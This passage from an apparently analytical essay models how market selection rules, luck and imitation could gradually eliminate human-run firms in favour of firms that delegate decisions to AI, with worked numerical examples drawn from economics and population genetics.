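Winter had earlier explained why such capabilities are hard to pass on. In a talk first circulated in 1968 and reissued as Winter (2004), *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, he compared a firm's know-how to baking. An accountant can work out what a cake costs from a list of ingredients that includes the hours of labour and oven time, but nobody can learn to bake one from that list. Even a full recipe contains instructions such as "stir until thick" that are easier to teach than to write down. A rival can often see the ingredients without being able to follow the recipe, which helps a good firm keep its advantage. The firm can also lose the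 recipe. Winter remarked that when a finance specialist replaces a production engineer as president, the company's technique changes before the new president has made a phone call.

Winter also tested Friedman's argument directly in his 1964 doctoral dissertation, using simple models of an industry in which profitable firms grow and others shrink. He recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016) that the conclusion that maximisers win depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) re-examined the conditions Winter thought necessary and noted that Winter's critique is far less well known than Friedman's essay.

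### When do markets select the better firm?

Blume and Easley's 2002 paper states some of these conditions exactly. In their model, each firm has one owner, who can't borrow or sell shares. Every year the owner decides how much of the firm's revenue to spend and how much to reinvest. There is no luck, and everybody foresees prices correctly.

They proved that an owner's fate depends on the firm's return on extra investment multiplied by the owner's patience, meaning how much next year's money is worth to them today. If the result of this multiplication stays far enough above another owner's for long enough, the other firm's share of all capital shrinks towards zero. The owner of the shrinking firm isn't making a mistake, because it makes sense to take money out of a poorer investment and spend it.

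For example, suppose that Ann's firm earns 10% a year on its capital, that Ben's earns 8%, and that they start with the same amount. Ann reinvests 90% of her revenue and Ben reinvests 95%. Ann's capital is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 each year, and Ben's by 1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026. After 20 years, Ben's firm is twice the size of Ann's, even though hers earns a higher return. If the returns stay the same, Ben's firm has about 97% of their combined capital after a century.

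If both owners are equally patient, the firm with the consistently higher return wins, as Friedman expected. Even a small gap in returns is enough if it lasts, so human-run firms can take little comfort from this result. But owners who are content to take less money out can keep a less efficient firm going, and a family that cares about running its own business might do so.

The long-run result can also differ from the textbook one even when only profit-maximising firms have any capital left. Blume and Easley give examples in which price changes keep altering how the firms rank by profit, and the industry cycles for ever or moves chaotically.

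Outside investors do not reliably fix this. If they all forecast correctly, they never fund a badly run firm, so it never opens and selection plays no role. If their forecasts differ, some will back the wrong firms. Blume and Easley constructed cases in which these investors grow wealthier and keep badly run firms in business indefinitely.

Financial markets can strongly reward the better forecaster. Suppose two traders bet against each other on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One believes the chance is 60% and the other 50%. If each spreads their money in proportion to these beliefs, the ratio of the better forecaster's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the ratio is about 7.5 times what it was, so a better forecaster who started with half of their combined money has 88% of it.

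The general version of this result requires that traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible event. It can fail when some of those bets are unavailable. Blume and Easley describe a market in which over-optimistic traders push up asset prices until well-informed traders sensibly save less. As a result, the optimists eventually end up with the wealth.

### Harming a rival can beat maximising profit

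Friedman's argument assumes that the firm most likely to survive is the one that maximises its profit. Mark Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) that this can be false when firms compete with one another for survival. A firm can give up some of its own profit in a way that costs its rivals more, which gives it a better chance of survival than they have. Biologists and economists call such behaviour spite.

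Suppose that two firms sell the same product, which costs $10 a unit to make, and that the price in dollars is 130 minus the total number of units sold that day. If each firm sells 40 units, the price is $50 and each earns $1,600 a day. Each is maximising its profit given the other's output. If the first firm raises its output to 50, the price falls to $40. The first firm then earns $1,500 a day, which is $100 less than before, and the second earns $1,200, which is $400 less.

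Whether this helps depends on the survival rule. If only the firm with the higher profit survives, the aggressor wins. Under a loss threshold, the outcome depends on the firms' fixed costs, such as rent. If these are $1,000 a day, both firms survive and the aggressor earns $100 a day less than before. If they are $1,300, the aggressor still makes $200 a day after paying them, while its rival loses $100 a day and eventually closes. The rival could match the increase to 50, but then each firm would earn $1,000 before fixed costs and both would lose money.

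Spite works best among a few large competitors. One bakery among thousands can't lower the price of bread by baking more. With few competitors, however, survival by relative performance may favour the firm most willing to damage the others over the one that makes the best decisions.

### Copying the best

Imitation can wipe out profits in the same market even if no firm intends harm. Suppose each firm copies the output of whichever firm earned more. One firm tries 50 units and earns $1,500 while the other earns $1,200. The other copies it, and both then earn $1,000. One of them next tries 60 units and earns $600 while the other earns $500. When the other copies that too, the price falls to the unit cost of $10, and both earn nothing.

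The firms stay at the output where price equals cost. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that sells more earns more, so copying it pushes output up. Once the price is below cost, the firm that sells more loses more, so copying its rival pushes output back down. By always imitating the more successful firm, they have driven their profits from $1,600 to zero. Fernando Vega-Redondo (1997) proved a general version in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. If firms usually copy the most profitable competitor and only occasionally experiment at random, then in the long run they will nearly always produce where price equals marginal cost, however few of them there are.

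In the example, no type of firm is better than another and no firm closes, but the two firms end up at the edge of Alchian's loss threshold, where any extra cost would put them out of business. Imitation can therefore make survival harder for human-run firms even when the copied practice has made no firm better at producing anything.

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested this kind of copying in the laboratory. Participants played firms that chose how much to produce, and the experimenters varied the information they received. Markets became more competitive when participants learned how much each rival had produced and earned, which tended to drive down profits, and less competitive when participants knew more about demand and costs. The experiment didn't test which firms survive.

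## How does a small efficiency gain become elimination?

A delegating firm with an efficiency edge of a tenth of the spread of luck beats a human-run firm 52.8% of the time. An edge this small can eliminate human-run firms from an industry only if its effects accumulate from round to round, and how fast they accumulate depends on the survival rule.

The comparison below tracks the human-run share of an industry as it falls from 50% to 1%. Its figures are original calculations from stated assumptions, not published estimates. They apply to industries with thousands of firms, because chance alone can eliminate either type when there are only a few competitors.

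### Growth in proportion to results

Under the gentlest rule, no firms close, but better firms grow faster. Suppose that each of the 10,000 firms has $50 million of capital and that its owners take out $10 million a year. The average human-run firm earns $10 million, so it stays the same size. The average delegating firm earns $11 million, reinvests the extra $1 million and grows by 2% a year. Suppose also that luck plays no role and that profits and payouts rise in proportion to capital, so the 2% gap in growth persists.

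The odds, meaning the ratio of human-run to delegating capital, are easier to follow than the shares. They start at 1 and are divided by 1.02 each year, so their logarithm starts at 0 and falls by ln 1.02 = 0.0198 a year. A human-run share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or log odds of −ln 99 = −4.595. Reaching that takes 4.595/0.0198, or about 232 years. The human-run share is down to a third after 35 years and to 12% after a century.

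At the end there are still 5,000 human-run firms, each with the same $50 million, next to 5,000 delegating firms with nearly $5 billion each. If the whole industry also expands by 1% a year, the human-run firms are ten times as large as when they started but still have only 1% of the capital. If the industry's total size is fixed, they must shrink to a fiftieth of their original size. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, showed that the shares follow the same path in either case, so you can't tell from a falling share whether the firms are shrinking. A supplier who sells to human-run firms cares about their absolute size, while share matters more for countries that may go to war with each other.

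The continuous version of this rule is the replicator equation, the standard model in evolutionary game theory of how the mix of strategies in a population changes over time. If x is the share of one type, x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between the two types' results. For a given difference, the change is fastest when the types are equally common and slows as either becomes rare.

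*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives two interpretations of this equation. In genetics, it describes individuals that reproduce in proportion to their fitness. In a culture, it describes individuals who imitate others that are doing better, with a probability proportional to the expected gain. For an industry, the same curve could therefore mean that delegating firms outgrow human-run ones or that human-run firms convert, and an economist could not tell which from the shares alone.

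Human-run firms can escape this rule if their owners take out slightly less, $9 million a year instead of $10 million. The firms would then also grow by 2% and keep half of the capital indefinitely, much as Ben's patience made up for his lower return in the example based on Blume and Easley.

Higher profits for every firm can also slow the takeover. Suppose that the number of copies each firm has in the next round is proportional to its type's average profit, which is $10 million for human-run firms and $11 million for their competitors. The human-run share then falls to 1% in about 48 rounds. If a boom adds $20 million to every firm's profit, the ratio falls from 11 to 10 to 31 to 30, and the decline takes about 140 rounds. The gap is still $1 million, but it is a smaller fraction of each firm's profit.

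### A price that falls to the lower cost

Under a loss threshold, a 2% cost advantage can leave higher-cost firms in business forever or eliminate them within a few years. Suppose that human-run firms make a product for $100 a unit and delegating firms make it for $98. At a price of $101, the human-run firms earn $1 a unit and the delegating firms earn $3. Both types make money, so both survive. But the 2% cost gap triples the profit per unit, which attracts new firms.

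If the newcomers delegate too, their extra output pushes the price down. At $100, the human-run firms break even, but a newcomer can still earn $2 a unit, so entry continues. It stops at $98, when delegating firms also break even. A human-run firm that sells a million units a year now loses $2 million a year. If it has $10 million in reserves, it lasts five years.

Halving the cost gap would not save the human-run firms. If their costs were $100 and their rivals' were $99, the price would fall to $99 and the human-run firms' reserves would run out after ten years.

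Whether human-run firms survive depends on how far the price falls. If newcomers are also human-run, they have no reason to enter once the price reaches $100, and everyone survives. If delegating firms can't expand or multiply enough to supply the whole market, buyers must pay at least $100 for the rest of what they want from human-run firms. The price then stays there, and the delegating firms keep earning $2 a unit. Human-run firms may also be able to cut their costs, for instance by paying workers less, as in one version of Imas and colleagues' model, or charge more because some customers value their product differently.

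Biologists' models of fixed thresholds behave in much the same way. Morsky and Bauch (2017), in *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices*, simulated 2,500 players of two types on a grid. Each player's result depended on its neighbours' types and on luck. Players whose results fell below a fixed threshold died, and every nearby survivor had an equal chance of filling the empty place, however far its result was above the threshold. The population stayed near its initial fifty-fifty mix when the threshold was low enough for both types to clear easily, and everyone died when it was very high.

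*Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) gives a condition for coexistence in a similar model without luck. If the threshold is low enough, every type can meet it in some mixes of types. Because results depend on who else is in the population, a population outside this safe range may move into it, lose some types or die out. Similarly, in the product market, the industry is in the safe range at $101 until cheaper, delegating firms enter and move it out.

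### A cut by rank

Under top-share survival, a small efficiency gain can eliminate firms without any change in price. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 firms with a $10 million spread of luck and a $1 million edge, only the best half stay in business each year. In the first year, the cut-off is a profit of $10.5 million, and about 2,400 of the 5,000 human-run firms and 2,600 of the 5,000 delegating firms are above it. Then 5,000 newcomers arrive, each copying a survivor chosen at random, so the industry has about 4,800 human-run firms and 5,200 delegating ones. The next year, all 10,000 firms draw new luck and the cut is repeated.

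To derive a general formula, we measure results in units of the spread σ, so human-run firms average 0 and delegating firms average d, which is 0.1 here. The share of firms that stays is s, and the cut-off is z.

1. A human-run firm stays if its luck is above z. The chance of that is the area under the bell curve to the right of z.
2. A delegating firm needs luck of only z − d. Its chance is larger by the area of a thin strip of width d. The strip's height is about φ(z), the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, so the extra chance is about d × φ(z).
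3. Since the average chance of staying is s, the delegating firm's chance is larger in proportion by about d × φ(z)/s.
4. The odds of human-run to delegating firms among the survivors are therefore the old odds divided by 1 + d × φ(z)/s. Copying random survivors fills the empty places without changing these odds.
5. The logarithm of 1 plus a small number is about the small number itself, so each round lowers the log odds by about d × i, where i = φ(z)/s.

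When the best half survives, z is 0, φ(z) is 0.399 and i is 0.798. The log odds fall by 0.0798 a round, so the same fall of 4.595, from half to 1%, takes about 58 rounds. The table gives this calculation for cuts of different severity.

| Share of firms that stays | Cut-off z | i = φ(z)/s | Human-run share after one round | Rounds from half to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.28 | 0.195 | 49.5% | 236 |
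| 50% | 0 | 0.798 | 48.0% | 58 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.755 | 45.6% | 26 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.665 | 43.4% | 17 |

Geneticists have long used this result. Kimura and Crow (1978), in *Effect of overall phenotypic selection on genetic change at individual loci*, worked out how strongly truncation selection favours a gene that slightly raises some trait. The gene's advantage is its average effect on the trait, multiplied by the height of the trait's distribution curve at the culling cutoff and divided by the proportion kept. Replacing the gene with delegation and the trait with profit gives d × φ(z)/s.

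The formula is approximate because it ignores a small acceleration. As delegating firms become more common, the cut-off rises and becomes harder for the remaining human-run firms to reach. Recalculating the cut-off every round reduces the number of rounds from 236 to 224 for the mildest cut and from 58 to 56 for the next. The two harsher cases stay at 26 and 17.

Keeping 1% of firms instead of 50% makes survival fifty times scarcer, but speeds up the decline of human-run firms only about 3.3 times. A single round that keeps 1% still leaves human-run firms with 43% of the industry, because nearly all of the survivors got through by luck, which favours neither type. If cuts that severe came once a decade, the human-run share would take about 170 years to reach 1%, while a yearly cut of the bottom half would take 58. The arithmetic doesn't determine how long a round lasts, and how often real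 firms face anything like these cuts is an empirical question.

Doubling the edge halves the number of rounds needed. An edge of a hundredth of the spread needs ten times as many rounds as the original edge, or 576 for the cut that keeps half. Most of the change comes well before the end. With that cut and the original edge, the human-run share is about 31% after ten rounds and 8% after thirty.

A share of 1% is still a hundred firms. Each round divides the odds by roughly the same number, so the share never reaches zero in the formula, and going from a hundred firms to one takes about as long as going from half to 1%. The mildest cut in the table takes 236 rounds to reach 1%, and the 2% growth advantage takes 232. The two rules lower the log odds by almost the same amount each round, even though only the cut closes firms, a thousand a year.

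### The same cut without luck

Now suppose luck plays no part, so every human-run firm earns exactly $10 million and every delegating firm exactly $11 million. If the top half of firms survive, all 5,000 delegating firms stay and all 5,000 human-run firms are eliminated in one round. Keeping fewer than half would also eliminate every human-run firm.

A milder cut delays elimination only slightly. If 90% of firms stay, the thousand that close in the first year are all human-run. After newcomers copy the survivors, the human-run share is 44.4%. It then falls to 38.3%, 31.4%, 23.8%, 15.3% and 5.9%, and reaches zero in the seventh round. When luck also affected which firms survived, the same cut took 236 rounds to bring the share down to 1%.

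Without luck, the size of the edge doesn't matter. An extra dollar a year would eliminate the human-run firms as quickly as an extra million, because either puts every delegating firm ahead of every human-run one. Goldberg and Deb describe this as a general property of ranking methods. Under ranking, the next share of the best types depends only on their present share, whereas under proportional growth it also depends on how far apart the results are.

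The simplest form of tournament selection can be solved exactly. Firms meet in random pairs, and a newcomer copies the more profitable of the two. If human-run firms are slightly less profitable and luck plays no part, a human-run firm is copied only when both firms in the pair are human-run, so the human-run share is squared every round. However small the difference in profit, that share falls from 50% to 25%, then to 6.25%, and then to about 0.4% in three rounds.

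Between these extremes, the speed of elimination depends on the ratio of edge to luck. If luck has a spread of $1 million instead of $10 million, the same edge equals the whole spread, and a yearly cut of the bottom half takes the human-run share below 1% in five rounds. So if a model leaves out luck, any efficiency gain from AI, however small, can produce near-instant elimination.

### Two measures of selection intensity

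Two fields have put a number on selection intensity, and their numbers are different quantities.

#### The breeder's i

In animal and plant breeding, selection intensity (i in the table) is the gap between the average of the selected animals and the average of the herd, divided by the spread. It equals φ(z)/s because the average of a bell curve above z is the sum of t × φ(t) over all t above z, divided by s, the share above z. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* writes this sum as an integral, which equals φ(z).

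In the exam with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the top half of the class therefore averages 79, the top tenth 83.8 and the top hundredth 88.3. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* (2013), a draft textbook chapter on selection, explains that i depends only on the fraction saved if the trait follows a bell curve. A farmer who keeps the best tenth of the herd gets an i of 1.755 whether the trait is milk yield or weight. The formula also agrees with *Enhancing detection of polygenic adaptation*, a simulation study that excluded the bottom 20%, 50% or 80% of a population of 1,000 from breeding and puts the shifts at about 0.35, 0.80 and 1.40 standard deviations.

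The selection intensity i measures how far above average the survivors' results are. It also measures how fast one type takes over, because a high result is weak evidence that a competitor belongs to the type with the edge. The further above average the survivors are, the more of them belong to that type. The geneticist Douglas Falconer expressed this link as s = iD, where s is here the advantage of a gene and D is its effect as a share of the spread.

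*Common QTL Affect the Rate of Tomato Seed Germination* uses Falconer's equation in reverse, estimating how much a gene affects a trait from how much selection changed the frequency of a nearby genetic marker. An economist could do the same with firms. If half of all firms are human-run but only 45.6% of the most profitable tenth are, the implied average advantage of the other firms is about a tenth of a standard deviation in profitability.

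Computer scientists adopted selection intensity, i, for genetic algorithms, which search for a good solution by copying the better candidates and varying the copies. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, defines i as the rise in the population's average score after selection, divided by the spread of scores. He credits Heinz Mühlenbein and Dirk Schlierkamp-Voosen with introducing it to study how quickly these algorithms settle on one solution, and Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele with calculating it for a rank-based selection method.

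In his list, choosing the better of two random candidates has an intensity of 0.564. Multiplying this by an edge of 0.1 gives 0.056, the same figure that Rosen's formula gave for a knockout between delegating and human-run firms. Cutting the bottom half of a single ranked list also eliminates half of the field, but its intensity is 0.798. Random pairing is less intense because it sometimes matches two strong firms, one of which has to lose, or two weak firms, one of which gets through. If newcomers refilled the field after each round, the human-run share would take about 81 rounds to reach 1% with random pairs, against 58 with the single list.

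Cantú-Paz also showed that selection has two independent sources, which individuals die and which ones others copy. Suppose the worst tenth of firms close each year and newcomers copy only firms in the top tenth, instead of any survivor. The intensity rises from 0.195 to 0.351, and the time to reach 1% falls from 236 rounds to about 131. Copying only the top firms therefore nearly doubles the pace of change without more closures.

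He tested his calculations on a standard exercise whose candidates are strings of 500 ones and zeros, scored by the number of ones. Each new candidate mixes its parents' digits. Changing one digit shifts the score by about 0.09 of the initial spread, close to the edge in the running example. When two-way contests replace the whole population each generation, the formula he used predicts that every string will be all ones after about 62 generations. His simulations, averaged over 30 runs for each setting, confirmed the theory.

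Tiny advantages add up under repeated selection, at least in a computer simulation. As the strings become more alike, the spread of their scores shrinks, so each digit matters more. Warehouse fires, by contrast, do not become less frequent as firms become more alike.

Two methods with the same i can still affect the spread differently. Cantú-Paz warns that intensity describes only the change in the average, and Blickle and Thiele analysed the spread separately. The formula for firms also assumes that luck varies equally for both types. When the spreads differ, a severe cut can favour the type whose results vary more, even if that type has no edge.

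#### The game theorist's β

In evolutionary game theory, intensity usually means β, a number in a rule for copying. Two members of the population meet at random. The first takes the place of the second with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the first one's result minus the second one's. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used this rule to cover every degree of selection in one model. If β is zero, the outcome is a fair coin toss whatever the results. If β is very large, the one with the better result always wins. The formula comes from physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. Heat makes particles move so randomly that small differences in energy hardly matter, and a low β does the same to differences in profit.

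If the gap is $1 million and β is measured per million dollars, the better firm replaces the worse one 52.5% of the time when β is 0.1, 73% of the time when β is 1, and practically always when β is 10. When βΔ is small, where Δ is the gap, the probability is close to one half plus βΔ/4.

Unlike i, β has units. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. A β of 0.1 per million dollars is 0.0000001 per dollar, so the number can't be interpreted without knowing the units in which the model measures payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff has no effect, so a boom that raises all payoffs equally doesn't help the weaker firm, just as it wouldn't under a ranking.

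The two measures can be converted into each other when differences are small. Traulsen and colleagues showed that in a large population the share of a type changes at the rate x(1 − x) × tanh(βΔ/2), where tanh is a function that is nearly equal to its argument for small values and never exceeds 1. Let a round contain as many meetings as there are firms. The log odds then fall by about βΔ/2 per round under the copying rule and by d × i under the cut by rank. Since Δ is d times the spread σ, the two are equal when

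β = 2i/σ.

For the running example, where σ is $10 million, keeping 90% of firms corresponds to a β of 0.039 per million dollars, keeping half to 0.16, keeping a tenth to 0.35 and keeping a hundredth to 0.53. When half are kept, the average delegating firm would replace the average human-run firm in 54% of their meetings. The conversion also shows that models with no explicit luck can account for it through β, which falls as σ rises. Traulsen and colleagues similarly suggested that random variation in payoffs might act like a change in the temperature of selection.

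The equivalence fails when selection is very strong. Under the copying rule, the log odds can't fall by more than 1 per round because tanh can't exceed 1, so the human-run share takes at least 4.6 rounds to go from half to 1%, even with an infinite β. A cut by rank without luck takes one round. The copying rule is slower because each firm faces only a few others per round, while in the cut a human-run firm has to beat half of the industry.

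Like the replicator equation, the rule can describe either replacement or conversion. In Traulsen and colleagues' version, one individual replaces another. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) uses the same formula for players deciding whether to copy another player's behaviour, and calls β, the sensitivity of that decision to the difference in payoffs, "choice intensity". A human-run firm whose owners closely watch rivals' profits has a high β in this sense and may convert quickly, even if it is in no danger of closing.

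### What the result needs

The numbers of rounds in the table rest on conditions that are easy to state and easy to break.

In the calculation, delegating firms have the same advantage in round 58 as in round 1. If human-run firms gradually learned to match them, the advantage might instead halve every ten rounds. With a cut that keeps the best half, the log odds would then fall by about 1.2 in total, however long the contest went on, and the human-run share would level off at about 23%. If the advantage vanished suddenly after ten rounds, the share would stay at 31%. If it grew with each new generation of AI systems, the takeover would be faster.

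An edge of a tenth of the spread becomes decisive only if firms with the same edge face the same kind of test dozens of times. It does little in one round, even under the harshest cut in the table. If a single crisis closed 90% of an industry and competition then became mild again, the human-run share would fall from 50% to about 46%.

If newcomers don't copy survivors, the human-run share stays close to a half, as in the earlier example with 9,900 newcomers. Even a small departure from perfect copying stops the decline short of zero. If 99% of newcomers copy a random survivor and the other 1% are human-run regardless, perhaps because their founders like making decisions, a cut that keeps the best half leaves the human-run share settling at about 6%. The growth model doesn't require copying, because firms keep their own type and become larger. In the market with a falling price, it is enough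 that firms with lower costs can expand or that newcomers can use their methods.

A cut has this effect only if human-run and delegating firms compete for the same places in a single ranking. Suppose instead that each type serves its own customers, and the worst half of each group closes. Then 2,500 firms of each type survive, and copying within each group brings both back to 5,000. The human-run share stays at half, whether the edge is a tenth of the spread or ten times as large as the spread.

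Separating part of the market protects only the firms in that part. If 1,000 of the 5,000 human-run firms sell to customers who insist on dealing with people, those 1,000 compete only with one another and keep a tenth of the industry, while the other 4,000 dwindle. Elimination also requires ranking all firms by the same measure. If some buyers choose by price and others by how much they trust the people in charge, a cost advantage raises a firm's rank with the first group but may not with the second.

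## What do luck and risk-taking do to the result?

Suppose an industry has only 100 firms. People run 50 of them, and the other 50 delegate and have the usual efficiency edge of a tenth of the spread of luck. At the end of the year, only the most profitable firm stays in business. That firm is a delegating one about 56% of the time, so even a rule that closes 99 firms out of 100 favors the more efficient type only slightly. If newcomers then copy the survivor, the whole industry becomes human-run 44% of the time, even though human-run firms are less efficient.

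If luck follows a bell curve, the best of 100 results tends to lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The odds that it belongs to a delegating firm are then roughly e^(0.1 × 2.5), or 1.28 to 1, which gives the 56%. A single ranking of one year's profits can't separate the types better than that, however many firms it removes.

### Judging firms on many results

Good and bad luck in different years partly cancel out, while a delegating firm's edge adds up. Over T years, it gains an average of T × $1 million on a human-run firm. If luck is independent from year to year, the spread of a firm's total profit grows only to √T × $10 million. The gap is therefore a tenth of the spread after one year, half of it after 25 years ($25 million against $50 million), and equal to it after 100 years. In general, the ratio of the gap to the spread grows in proportion to √T.

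A delegating firm that wins a two-way contest 52.8% of the time after one year therefore wins 76% of the time after 100 years and 92% after 400. If the contest among 100 firms ranks them on 100 years of profits, the single survivor is a delegating firm about 94% of the time.

The number of independent results each firm gets before the cut matters, not the amount of time that passes. A lender that makes thousands of separate small loans might have 400 results within a week, while a drug company that runs two large trials a decade would need 2,000 years to get that many.

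Persistent luck stops this averaging. A shop that signed a cheap 50-year lease has the same good luck every year. If all luck were like that, the edge and the luck would grow at the same rate, and the edge would stay at a tenth of the spread. If only part of the luck is permanent, that part limits the edge. When a quarter of the variance in luck is permanent, the edge can reach at most 0.1/√0.25 = 0.2 of the spread, and a delegating firm wins at most 55.6% of two-way contests. Even when only 1% is permanent, the limit is 76%.

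Early luck can also have lasting effects because of how people respond to early results. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) models an organisation that wants to pick the abler of two workers but sees only who did better in each of two contests. In the model, the organisation should give the first winner a head start in the second contest, even when luck almost entirely decided the first. If luck follows a bell curve or a distribution with thinner tails, a worker who is lucky first and unlucky second is more likely to be selected than one who is unlucky first and lucky second. The model is about promotions, but an investor who gives more money to an industry's early leaders does something similar, so a lucky human-run firm could keep its lead over better rivals for years.

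### Luck with long tails

Harsher competition helps the better type only under some distributions of luck. Extreme results are far more common under a power law than under a bell curve. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) lists firm sizes, stock market movements and the demand for books on Amazon among the quantities in which economists have found power laws.

The table compares the bell curve with a power law under which the chance of a result above some high level falls to an eighth whenever that level doubles. In both cases, half of the firms delegate, the edge is a tenth of the spread, and one firm survives.

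| Firms competing for one place | Delegating firm wins, bell-curve luck | Delegating firm wins, power-law luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 51.7% |
| 10,000 | 59.5% | 50.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 61.9% | 50.1% |

With only two firms, the edge matters more under the power law. Most results lie close together and a few enormous ones account for much of the spread, so a small edge often decides a match in which neither firm gets an enormous result. With many firms, one of the enormous results nearly always wins, and a small edge has almost no effect on which firm gets it.

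Drugov and Ryvkin explain the difference by the gaps between neighbouring ranks. Among 100 firms with bell-curve luck, the best is on average 0.36 spreads ahead of the second best, so an edge of 0.1 has some chance of changing their order. Under the power law in the table, the average gap between the top two is about 2.4 spreads. With 10,000 firms, the power-law gap grows to about 11 spreads, while the bell-curve gap shrinks to about a quarter of a spread.

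The same gaps determine how hard contestants try. Drugov and Ryvkin studied identical, risk-neutral contestants who compete for a fixed prize budget. When luck is light-tailed, as in a bell curve, giving the whole budget to the winner produces the most effort. When luck is so heavy-tailed that the larger a lead is, the more likely it is to be larger still, effort is highest if everyone except the last-place contestant gets an equal prize. Ryvkin and Drugov also found, in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, that adding competitors can reduce total effort when tails are heavy. A rule that lets only one firm survive may therefore neither pick the better firms nor make firms try harder.

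Contestants may be able to choose how risky their results are as well as how hard they work. In the model in *Choosing Your Own Luck* (2025), they choose both, and giving the whole prize to the winner maximises expected effort for a wide variety of effort costs.

Long-tailed and persistent luck together can undo the effect of selection, even over many rounds. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skill added one point to a firm's performance, and luck added or subtracted a random amount. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%, and on average half of the new firms were skilled. When each firm drew new luck every period, the skilled share kept rising, whatever the distribution of luck. When each firm kept the luck it drew on entry, the skilled share still rose if luck was normally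 distributed, but under a very long-tailed distribution (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom) it rose at first and then fell back to nearly 50%.

Survivors of many cuts must all have had very high results, and only some kinds of luck make a very high result a sign of skill. Under the bell curve, 87% of firms scoring above 2 are skilled, and 94% of those scoring above 3. Under the long-tailed distribution, the share is 63% above 2, 53% above 10 and almost exactly half above 100, where the one extra point from skill is negligible.

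Denrell and colleagues proved that when luck is fixed at entry, skill eventually stops mattering in this way if and only if the distribution is long-tailed. One example is the log-normal distribution, which economists often use for sizes and incomes. The result also held when luck accumulates, with each period's draw added to the last, provided the cuts were severe enough. In this setting, firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than those that have lasted 20.

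### Disappearing by chance

A type can vanish even if it has no disadvantage. In a model the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, the population stays the same size. At each step, one member picked at random leaves, and a newcomer copies another member picked at random. The types' shares rise and fall at random until one reaches zero, and that type can't come back. Biologists call this random change genetic drift.

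If an industry starts with 50 human-run firms and 50 that delegate, and neither type has an advantage, chance alone eventually eliminates one type. Each is equally likely to disappear. On average, the industry replaces all its firms about 69 times before this happens. With 10,000 firms, it takes about 6,900 replacements, so this random drift has a serious effect only in small populations.

A small advantage improves a type's odds of taking over, and the improvement grows with the number of firms. Suppose newcomers are 2% more likely to copy any given delegating firm than any given human-run one. If half the firms delegate at the start, the delegating type takes over with probability 1/(1 + 1.02^(−N/2)), where N is the number of firms. The probability is 73% with 100 firms and more than 99.99% with 1,000. With six competitors, which is closer to the number of great powers or large aircraft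 makers, it is 51%.

Biologists use the rule of thumb that selection reliably removes a slightly inferior type only if its disadvantage is larger than one divided by the population size. For a 2% disadvantage, that requires more than about 50 competitors.

Drift can also eliminate the better type while it is rare. A single delegating firm among 999 human-run ones, with the same 2% edge, takes over the industry only about 2% of the time. Otherwise its line dies out, usually early. Replacement by copying is therefore much less certain to spread a new way of making decisions than in the calculations that start from an even split, unless many firms adopt it independently.

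Severe cuts make random drift matter again in large industries, because all new firms descend from a few survivors. When only 100 of the 10,000 firms survive, an average of 43 are human-run, but the number typically varies by about five either way. In about one round in ten, at least half of the survivors are human-run.

### When a wider spread beats a better average

So far, luck has had the same spread for human-run and delegating firms. Now suppose that human-run firms' results vary more, with a spread of 1.2 against 1 for delegating firms, while delegating firms keep their average lead of 0.1.

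With everything else unchanged, the survival threshold determines whether human-run or delegating firms survive more often. If firms need a result above 2.5, 1.9% of human-run firms survive, compared with 0.8% of delegating firms. If they need a result above −1.28, 86% of human-run firms survive, compared with 92% of delegating firms.

The advantage switches from one type to the other at a result of 0.6, which about 31% of each type exceed. A rank rule that keeps more than 31% of firms favours the delegating type, and one that keeps fewer favours the human-run type. If only the best 1% stay each round and newcomers copy them, delegating firms fall from half of the industry to less than 1% in five rounds, even though their average result is higher throughout.

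A firm whose average is higher by d and whose spread is larger by a fraction δ clears a cut-off z if its luck, measured in units of the ordinary spread, exceeds (z − d)/(1 + δ). For small d and δ, this is about z − d − zδ, so the extra spread has about the same effect as raising the average by zδ. It helps when the cut-off is above average, does nothing when the cut-off is at the average and hurts when it is below. To offset an edge of 0.1 in the average, a human-run firm needs 7.8% more spread when the best tenth survive and 4.3% more when the best hundredth do.

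March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about competition to be first. According to Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, part of his paper models many firms competing for the highest performance in an industry, each drawing its result from a bell curve with its own average and variance. As the number of firms grows, a higher average matters less and less, and in the limit the winner is likely to be the firm with the greatest variance. Firms with low averages therefore have a reason to take excessive risks.

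Most industries are far from the limit in March's result. Even when only one firm in 10,000 survives, a human-run firm needs about 2.7% more spread to offset an edge of 0.1. Averages still matter among a dozen competitors. March's argument is also about finishing first, so it doesn't apply under a mild loss threshold.

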